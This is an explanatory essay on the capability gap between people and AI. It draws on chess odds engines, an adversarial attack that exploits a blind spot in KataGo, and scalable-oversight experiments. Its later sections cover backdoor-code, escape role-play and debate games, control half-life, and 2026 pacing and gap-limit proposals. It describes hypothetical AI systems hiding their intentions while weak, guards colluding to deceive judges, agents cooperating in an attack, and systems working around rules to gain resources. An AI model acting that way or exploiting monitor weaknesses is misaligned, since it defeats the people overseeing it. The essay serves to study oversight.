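The project's own comparison gives a rough estimate of how much slower games help the human players. Without a rook, the engine performed at about 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and at 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. That gap of nearly 600 points is somewhat larger than the 500 or so points by which human play is usually estimated to improve between blitz and slow chess. The opponents were different people, so the comparison depends on how well their ratings match. In the queen-for-knight challenge, even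 one extra second per move mattered, because a win over the engine took more than 70 moves on average. That added over a minute to the three minutes on the player's clock.

This gives some support to the worry that a fast AI system would outrun its overseers. It also gives some support to making the system wait for human approval before an important step, which gives people more time to think, as a slower game does in chess, provided they can enforce the wait.

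### Playing the opponent

An ordinary chess engine chooses moves by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. The longer it searches, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so it prepares for an opponent who rarely errs. This works well in a normal game. But an engine playing without a queen will lose to perfect play whatever it does, so its search can't distinguish a move that sets a clever trap from one that makes the opponent's win easy.

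Suppose a player can choose between two moves. The first loses slowly against any competent opponent. The second wins unless the opponent finds the one correct reply, which is hard to see, in which case it loses at once. A perfect opponent beats both moves, but against a human who finds the reply one time in five, the second move wins four games out of five.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed the search to take advantage of this. When it is the opponent's turn, the engine explores replies as usual up to a set limit, then picks among them at random in proportion to how often it had explored each one by then. The imagined opponent therefore stays fallible however long the engine searches for its own moves. With the ordinary method at queen odds, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23% at 100 positions per move to 35% at 800, then fell to 25% at 20,000. With the new method,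 it rose throughout, from 37% to 58% to 82%. The same change gained the Leela odds engines about 150 rating points against people online.

Training also affects how well an engine plays with missing pieces. A standard network, the part of the engine that evaluates positions, learns from games between equals who start with all their pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that such networks sometimes evaluated positions as if the missing bishops were still on the board. The developers retrained a network on games in which one side started without a knight and the other was an engine that imitated strong human play. From these games, the network could learn which positions people handle badly and which openings suit a side with fewer pieces. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the new network then played 18 unofficial games at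 knight odds against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2. In three earlier matches against grandmasters at the same odds, another engine had won 3 games and lost 10. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that finding the best moves matters much less in odds chess than creating and maintaining tension, even if this means giving up more pawns.

In fast chess, superior skill can overcome a large material advantage, even when a top player holds it. Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading blitz players, lost a blitz match 14 to 2 with an extra knight. With an extra rook he lost 9½ to 4½, a much smaller improvement than he had expected.

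titotal half expected something like this. Reflecting on the rook games, titotal suggested that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at such odds by choosing traps that suited the opponent. So the 2023 experiment measured how well an engine plays from behind when nobody has prepared it to, and people who want to know what resources would hold off a capable AI system should ask what it could do with preparation. Every later estimate of the break-even point is also provisional, since the engines are still improving. But the limit has not gone away. In slow games, the project still expects a strong grandmaster to hold his own with an extra knight.

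How much an advantage helps also depends on who has it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level and about 600 to one rated 1800, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Likewise, armies and power stations would help people less in a conflict with an AI system if they didn't know how to use them against it.

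### A superhuman player with a blind spot

In Go, the weaker side has won without a head start. In the best-known case, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Their program won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was already well above the best professionals. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take a good home computer over an hour.

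A player in Go captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo's network misjudges such rings and does not defend in time. It typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group.

The attacking program is bad at Go in general. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, a cycle that a single rating cannot represent. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never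 lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training, and the original attack almost stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this fix and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each. The first new fix was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to close them. The second replaced KataGo's type of network with a different one, in case the design itself caused the flaw. The second row below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work that adds a result for KataGo at a higher search setting.

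| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added examples, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring. A human who understands one ring can deal with the others, but the programs seemed to learn each variant separately. Since a different type of network had the same flaw, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and so rarely faces unusual strategies. They found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The newest network they tested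 dates from May 2024, so later ones may be harder to beat.

This is limited good news for people who hope to keep control of a more capable AI system. A system can be far above human level on average and still have a flaw that a weaker opponent can exploit every time. But people had used and studied KataGo since 2019 without noticing the ring trick. Wang and colleagues found it by training a program that could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. This took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo had. KataGo also stayed the same throughout, whereas an AI system that people were fighting might not let them practise on a copy and might change after a loss.

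The Go attacker and the Leela odds engines both won by preparing for a particular, fallible opponent. This preparation helped the weaker player in Go and the stronger player in chess. People can study an AI system closely if they have copies of it, and an AI system can study people through the vast record they have left. Flaws like KataGo's would also be a problem in a system that people used to guard against other AI systems.

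### What prediction cannot reach

Extra skill brings little benefit in some tasks. Heninger and Johnson give two reasons in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), written for AI Impacts. A task may be so hard that nobody could do it much better than people do now. Their main example is predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Or a task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. Some models of oversight include a plateau of this kind, a level of ability beyond which more makes no difference.

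As a toy example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop any whole-number part, so that 0.6 becomes 0.2. Then repeat these steps with each result. Suppose the true starting number is 0.3001 but a forecaster's instrument reads 0.3000.

| Step | True number | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3001 | 0.3000 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.6032 | 0.6000 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.3024 | 0.2000 | 0.1024 |
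| 12 | 0.2096 | 0.8000 | 0.5904 |

The measurement error doubles at every step, and after twelve steps the forecast is worthless. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the forecaster already knows the rule exactly and makes no arithmetic mistakes. A more precise instrument would help a little. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so each thousandfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by about ten steps.

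Weather behaves in roughly this way. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten they become worse than guesses based on past records for the same place. They argue that no intelligence could remove the last of the error, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure atoms. They also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI system to manipulate people precisely over a long period. This is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows how much the chaos in single nerve cells affects what a person does. A manipulator also may not need such precision. Advertisers and fraudsters succeed without knowing how any one person will respond, because they only need enough people to respond. Forecasting contests between people and AI systems test more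 directly how far skill improves predictions about human affairs.

### Steering without foresight

A companion essay, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, calculates that a forecast of a pinball's path fails after about a dozen bounces. It concludes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. Commenters objected that good players still do consistently well. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flipper, and keep it away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. One commenter quoted the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. The essay had already described this technique in a footnote, but as a way to avoid chaos rather than as evidence against its conclusion.

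The toy example shows why steering is easier than forecasting. Suppose someone wants the number to follow the forecast path, and at each step can read it to within 0.0001 and nudge it slightly. Each nudge brings the number back to within 0.0001 of the path, and the next doubling raises the error to at most 0.0002 before the next nudge corrects it. Nudges no larger than 0.0003 can keep the number close to the path indefinitely, even though nobody could have predicted it thirteen steps ahead without them.

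A long reply to the pinball essay argues that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the superheated gas in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast, fairly simple controllers hold it in place. A commenter in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the discussion of the AI Impacts essay, adds that a capable planner would prefer plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

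These replies refute the claim that chaos alone severely limits what an AI system could achieve. But steering a chaotic system still requires observing it and acting on it faster than errors grow. If the person in the toy example could correct the number only every twelfth step, a reading error of 0.0001 would grow to about 0.4 between corrections, and the steering would fail. Pinball and tokamaks give feedback in a fraction of a second, but it may take years to find out whether a new drug, law or alliance is working.

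### Waiting for the world

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, included the speed of feedback in a broader account in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land, as one input among several, and asking how much an extra unit adds when the other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots are of little use when it has run out of planes.

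His list of what slows intelligence down starts with the speed of the outside world. Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, and an experiment that needs the result of an earlier one has to wait for it. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People also impose limits through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. And nothing can break physical laws, such as the speed of light.

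Slow steps limit how much faster thinking can speed up a project. One commenter on the pinball essay says that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, produce and approve it. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would save two days out of more than 365, or about half of one per cent. If thinking takes up a share *s* of a project and everything else takes as long as before, infinitely fast thinking can speed up the project by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). A tenfold gain is possible only if thinking took up at least 90% of the time. Even MIRI's imagined nation of scientists would finish a project at that 90% threshold only about ten times faster.

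Skill can also reduce the share of time spent waiting. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments, runs them in parallel, and replaces some with simulations or quicker tests on cells. Amodei expected intelligence to get around more of the other limits over time, but never to remove them entirely. He guessed that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That is about a tenfold speed-up from what he imagined as millions of copies of a system, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. His guess is bold about medicine but much more cautious than MIRI's picture about the returns to intelligence. Neither figure comes from a measurement.

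These limits do not slow helpful and harmful projects equally. A system trying to cure a disease with people's consent has to go through trials, satisfy regulators and overcome public doubt, while one trying to take power can ignore the rules, although it still has to wait for physical experiments and factories. Human institutions may therefore delay the benefits of a capable AI more than the harm. However, a takeover requires more caution than medical research, because researchers can follow a failed drug trial with another, whereas a failed takeover could alert everyone, and people might notice any test beforehand.

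### From the board to the world

Games are useful evidence because they allow many trials, clear results and an exact count of each side's resources. The odds matches show that superior skill can offset a large material deficit, that how large a deficit it can offset depends on preparation and time, and that a player with a large enough deficit still loses. The numbers don't carry over from chess to a conflict between people and AI. Nobody knows whether people's lead in resources over a future AI system would be worth a queen, a knight or something with no equivalent in chess.

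Superior skill could in some ways achieve more in the real world than in chess. Chess players take turns, whereas a fast AI system could make thousands of moves before people made one. Chess players also see the whole board and know they are playing, but MIRI and a reader of titotal's post both expected a hostile superintelligence to hide its intentions while it was weak. titotal agreed that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. Chess pieces can't change sides, but some of the Aztecs' neighbours did when Cortés arrived.

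A closed game also leaves out moves that break the rules. A commenter in the discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* notes that a losing chess player could at most flip over the board, which would probably just count as a forfeit. Outside a game, there may be no referee to penalize such a move. The long reply to the pinball essay lists ways to get a high score without playing well, such as paying a professional to play, steering the ball with magnets or opening the back of the machine. An AI system trying to gain more resources might likewise look for ways around the rules.

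Other differences favour people. They could switch off an AI system while it still depends on their computers, and chess has no equivalent move. The victories in these games also all came after a great deal of practice. By December 2025, people had played more than a million games against Leela's odds engines, and the developers used the results to improve them. The attackers of KataGo practised for thousands of processor-days against an opponent that never changed. An AI system that planned to seize power could practise parts of the task, such as persuasion or hacking, but it could not rehearse the whole contest against the real opponent.

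Humans' lead in resources can also shrink. In the discussion of the pinball essay, one participant argued that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. Another replied that people who don't worry about AI are giving AI systems as many stones as they can. Companies do this whenever they connect a system to their money, software or machines, usually to make the system more useful. A lead that is large enough now may therefore be too small in a few years, even if the AI system becomes no more skilful.

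## How does oversight change as the gap widens, and can the gap be kept small?

Oversight means people or trusted systems checking an AI system's work and being able to correct or stop it. When the system is more capable than people, weaker AI systems that they already trust can do much of the checking. Researchers call methods "scalable oversight" if they should still work when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. Several leading developers have published plans that rely on such methods. How well these methods would work depends on how quickly the overseer's chance of success falls as the capability gap grows. Until 2025, most arguments about that were qualitative.

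### Four games between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an evader. They had up to 14 language models play both roles against one another, and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as evader. They measured general ability with a third rating, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

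They expected skill in a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, a player is hopeless, and being slightly cleverer doesn't help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line with ability. It levels off once the player has nothing left to learn about the game, as happens in noughts and crosses.

To test this on a simple case, they asked models to write programs for a counting game. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by opening with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The ratings roughly followed the expected pattern, staying flat among weak models, then rising, then flattening again once models found the winning method.

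The four oversight games were harder. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer decides who is right. In Mafia, five overseers discuss and vote on which player is secretly working against them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a short program for a hidden function. In Wargames, a role play, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates and decides what happens.

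| Game | Evader's skill as general ability rises | Overseer's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Flat | Rises |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Nearly flat |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises |

The slope of the rising part is how many points of skill in the game a model gains for each point of general ability. The overseer's and evader's slopes both matter because progress in AI usually improves both sides. Suppose the two start with equal skill in the game, and both gain 200 points of general ability. If the evader's slope is 2 and the overseer's is 1, the evader ends up 200 points ahead in the game, and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slopes are swapped, it rises to 76%.

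By this measure, general progress helped the overseer in three of the four games. The Debate result held for three of the four sets of questions the researchers tried, but neither side improved much on the fourth.

Backdoor Code is the worrying case, but evaders gained there because stronger models more often altered the program in a way that still passed its original tests. Among programs that passed, overseers caught those from strong and weak models about equally often. These gains must end once nearly every altered program passes, so the steep slope may not continue.

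### Checking in steps

A single overseer may have little chance against a much stronger system, but a series of checks across smaller gaps might work better. In nested oversight, a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, people trust the stronger system too and use it to check the next, continuing up to the system they want to oversee. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

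Adding a step makes every contest more even, but it also adds another occasion to fail. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final system is D points above the first overseer in general ability. Suppose also that the game favours overseers, so that an overseer leads an evader of equal general ability by L points. With n equal steps, the model of Engels and colleagues gives

chance of success = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D/n − L)/400))]^n

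For a general gap of 800 points, the results are:

| Number of steps | Overseer leads by 600 at equal ability | Neither side leads at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

With the 600-point lead, four steps nearly triple the chance of success, and eight are slightly worse than four. Without a lead, extra steps lower the chance of success, so the best plan is a single check, even though it fails 99 times in a hundred. Nested oversight therefore helps only when overseers already have an advantage. Even when that advantage is enormous, the best number of steps is only about one for every 174 points of general gap.

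Engels and colleagues then applied the same calculation to the lines they had fitted to the four games. For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the modelled chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Larger gaps lowered these rates further. The Debate rate is barely better than chance. It is much higher than the others mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

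Wargames has the lowest figure despite its favourable slopes, which implies that the first overseer starts well behind. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer has the advantage at equal ability and general progress adds more to the overseer's skill than to the evader's.

These percentages are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The 14 models spanned only 274 points of general rating, so the researchers had to extend the fitted lines beyond their data to get the figures for 400 points, which assumes that skill doesn't level off before then. They ran only single contests and calculated the ladders afterwards, assuming that the result of one step does not affect the next.

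The evaders were also role-playing because a prompt told them to, and a system that is good at describing an escape may be unable to carry one out. The games were simple too; for instance, the hidden functions were often obvious to a human reader. Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect which answers people like, and no human served as an overseer in any of the games. The experiment is better evidence that the task matters a great deal than for any particular success rate.

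### How long control would last

Even a high success rate may not be enough if people have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues call the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they call apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000.

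Suppose that every period of length τ brings a probability p of losing control for good. The chance of still being in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). The control half-life is the time at which this chance falls to one half:

half-life = τ × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p)

If p is 10% and the period is a year, the half-life is about 6.6 years, and the chance of still being in control after 13 years is about a quarter. Christiano's November estimate for a single year was close to 10%, but he gave no figure for later years.

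| Chance of permanent failure per period | Half-life, one period a year | Half-life, four periods a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 17 years |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 1,700 years |

The bottom row uses the limit of one in 10,000 per year that Engels and colleagues cite for core damage in US nuclear reactors. The last column shows why the speed of AI progress matters even if oversight of each system gets no worse. If the risk comes with each new generation of systems, developers who release four generations a year reach the half-life in a quarter of the time it takes those who release one.

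The formula assumes that p stays the same, which is unlikely. It would rise if the gap widened faster than oversight improved, and fall if researchers learned from each generation. If p started at 10% a year and halved every year, the chance of staying in control would level off at about 81% instead of eventually falling below one half.

### Newer tests of weaker supervisors

Tests from 2026 suggest that general ability is often not what limits a supervisor. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave nine language models a monitoring task for which the researchers could calculate the best possible score. With the clearest evidence, a 20-line program could score perfectly, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not do detectably better, although a sample of nine would reveal only a large effect. The same models scored close to 100% when the researchers told them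 what to compare.

A short instruction may help more than a stronger monitor when people can describe the failure in advance. Instructions help less with a new kind of failure, because nobody would know what to write in them.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) had AI supervisors watch other AI agents at work and decide whether to interrupt them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was statistically tied for first place with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These two also wrote the most reasoning at each checkpoint. DeepSeek wrote about 8,700 tokens (word fragments) and Gemini about 5,900, compared with about 1,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest effort setting. This pattern fits the idea that a weaker supervisor can make up some of the gap by using more computing power, though two models are too few to show that the extra reasoning caused the better results.

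Supervising a stronger worker may also lead to more false alarms. In the same test, supervisors raised false alarms in 18% of cases when the strongest worker was succeeding, compared with 8% for the weaker workers. They may have mistaken sound but unfamiliar work for errors. A supervisor that often interrupts good work wastes time, and the people in charge might start ignoring it. The test can't show whether supervisors also miss more of a strong worker's failures, because every failed run came from the weaker workers.

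Criticising a stronger model's answers may be easier than judging them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model commented on a stronger model's answers without having to solve the problem or give a verdict. Its comments could improve those answers, and training on the better comments helped the stronger model follow instructions and answer difficult science questions. These gains depended heavily on the quality of the comments. The stronger model had no incentive to mislead its critic, so the result applies more to mistakes than to deliberate evasion.

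Little of this research has reached everyday use, as far as outsiders can tell. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight methods in production. Developers do apply some "control" techniques to agents while they run. These techniques assume that a system may be working against its supervisors, but nobody has yet demonstrated a full argument that they make it safe to deploy a powerful system with bad aims.

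### Letting each generation check the next

Some people who are optimistic about control think the large capability gap in the usual takeover story need never arise. Developers build AI systems in a series, test them along the way, and can choose not to deploy one that is far more capable than the last. If the most capable systems that people trust always supervise the next one, its supervisors will be nearly as capable as it is and can greatly outnumber it. Developers could also give the new system less computing power than its supervisors until they were confident about its aims. If those aims turned out to be bad, it could not take over, and people could correct it and try again.

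This plan answers the claim that humanity gets only one attempt. It also gives trusted systems a reason to be careful, since a system that shares people's aims would not want to hand power to a successor that might not share them. But keeping each step small does not keep the whole gap small. Suppose ability were a single quantity, and people could reliably check a system 1.1 times as capable as they are. If each system then checked a successor 1.1 times as capable as itself, the 24th system would be nearly ten times as capable as people. People would then depend on a long chain of checks that they could no longer inspect.

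Errors compound along such a chain. If each check is 99% reliable and fails independently, all 24 succeed 79% of the time. At 95% reliability, the figure is 29%. Real checks would not be independent, and Engels and colleagues note that this could make failure more or less likely. A system that passed one check despite a subtle flaw might miss the same flaw in its successor, but a method that had worked at five levels might be more likely to work at the sixth.

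A guard could well share flaws with the system it watches, because developers train successive systems in similar ways and on much the same material. The ring trick that beat KataGo also beat several other leading Go programs, so any of them would have been a poor guard against it. A guard might also collude with the system it watches. The Debate experiments assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Separate agents did cooperate in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Guards that differ in design and training, and that have no private way to communicate with the system they watch, would make both problems less likely.

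Critics add that an AI system's good behaviour when it has little power is weak evidence of how it would behave with more. An employee who can be trusted with ten dollars might still steal a billion, and one who was planning to steal would be careful with the ten. Defenders reply that developers can run thousands of copies of an AI system through staged temptations, which no employer can do with an employee. This is a real advantage, but it depends on the system being unable to tell a staged temptation from a real one.

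The plan could also fail if AI development outpaces checking. If AI systems help to build their successors, new generations might arrive after 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1½, with each interval half the last. A check that takes three months would be quick enough for the first three generations but too slow for the fourth. The fourth and all later generations would arrive within three months of the third, in the time it takes to do one check. Real progress would not follow this series for long, because it would run into limits such as the supply of chips and the time that experiments take. But checking would still have to speed up along with development. AI systems might do much of the checking and safety research themselves, but people would then depend on them even more.

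### Buying time

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had become convinced of the need for a slowdown over the previous few months, because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed the faster progress mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, and warned that this could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

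He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that outsiders can verify its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law now stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

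Amodei argued, without proposing a halt, that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He based this on his judgement of what they could now learn from current models, and no measurement shows how much a year of research improves safety. The argument is strongest for problems that researchers can already study in today's systems, because problems that appear only in more capable ones would remain after the delay.

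*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined legislation that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If each model is needed to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait at most six, however fast research becomes. That would stop the runaway series in the example above. But the rule would not limit how much each generation improves on the last, so Amodei also wants companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing.

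Anthropic has taken some of these steps by itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. It also postponed its next flagship model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from increasing capabilities to safety and security work. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

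*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when training starts. It also objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. The post does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's stock-market filing also mentions a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

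Evaluators embedded in AI companies are supposed to solve this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says neither gives them the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't.

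Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to come with restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, so that Beijing could not use the slowdown to overtake the United States.

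That condition makes an international agreement harder to reach. The heads of several rival companies expressed support after the September essay, but the US and Chinese governments, which matter most, did not. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

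### A limit on the gap itself

OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman accepted that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This is close to Aguirre's argument about the slow chief executive.

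Of all these proposals, this one deals most directly with the capability gap, and it requires a way to measure that gap. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports some drawbacks that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. The figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

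A more basic difficulty is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, while a capability gap is between a model and the people or systems that oversee it. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they plan, or in how much computing power and access their owners give them. A perplexity threshold would therefore need separate evidence about what people can still oversee at that level.

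OpenAI's suggestion for the first threshold goes some way towards this. It would test whether developers can still monitor the model reliably, which the company says has become harder as models have become more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay published on 22 November, in which Pachocki called on developers to agree on how much monitoring should improve at each threshold. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits.

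### Many systems instead of one

Competition might also keep any single system from getting too far ahead. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed, not a single winner. If several developers have systems of similar ability, a system that tried to seize power would face opponents nearly as capable as itself. Amodei likewise expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

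Whether this works depends on whether extra ability helps the defender more than the attacker, as in the four oversight games. More developers also mean more chances for a system to escape. If each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance per year of producing a system that escapes its control, the chance of at least one escape in a given year is nearly 10%. Ten developers are safer than one only if the other nine are willing and usually able to contain the escaped system before it does lasting harm. Their own systems would also have to be free of the flaw that caused the first one to escape.

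Competition keeps the capability gap between AI systems small, but it doesn't limit the gap between those systems and people. Ten evenly matched systems could all be far more capable than anyone overseeing them, and they might cooperate in ways that benefit themselves and harm people.

It also makes pacing harder. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Each additional competitor increases the pressure to cut such a pause short and adds another party that has to agree to a joint slowdown.

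## How far ahead of people are AI systems in late 2026, and have any acted beyond human control?

In late 2026, the capability gap between AI systems and people depends heavily on the kind of work. The evidence is clearest in mathematics, because a proof is either correct or not, regardless of who finds it. For hacking, some of the most detailed evidence comes from an attack that no person planned.

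### A proof that nobody has read in full

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. This conjecture, the Riemann Hypothesis, implies that the error in the standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number. For one billion, the square root is about 32,000, and the formula's estimate of nearly 51 million primes is off by about 1,700. Mathematicians tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

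On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof has 17 million lines, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

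1. Experts had vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people ran the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of these programs come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof. The checks also used a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The certificate covers Riemann's original hypothesis, though Alpöge says his method also proves a broader version.

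Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, doubted that any human was about to find such a proof, though he expected simpler ones exist. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes him and describes how quickly AI had been advancing. In August, Anthropic had reported only a partial result related to the hypothesis. In September, OpenAI said one of its models had solved a famous problem about the equations for moving fluids. By late November, that proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not finished checking it. According to BetaKit, Christiano said the advances AI produced in mathematics in October surpassed those of the previous decade. This is his judgement rather than a count, but Conrey's surprise is consistent with it.

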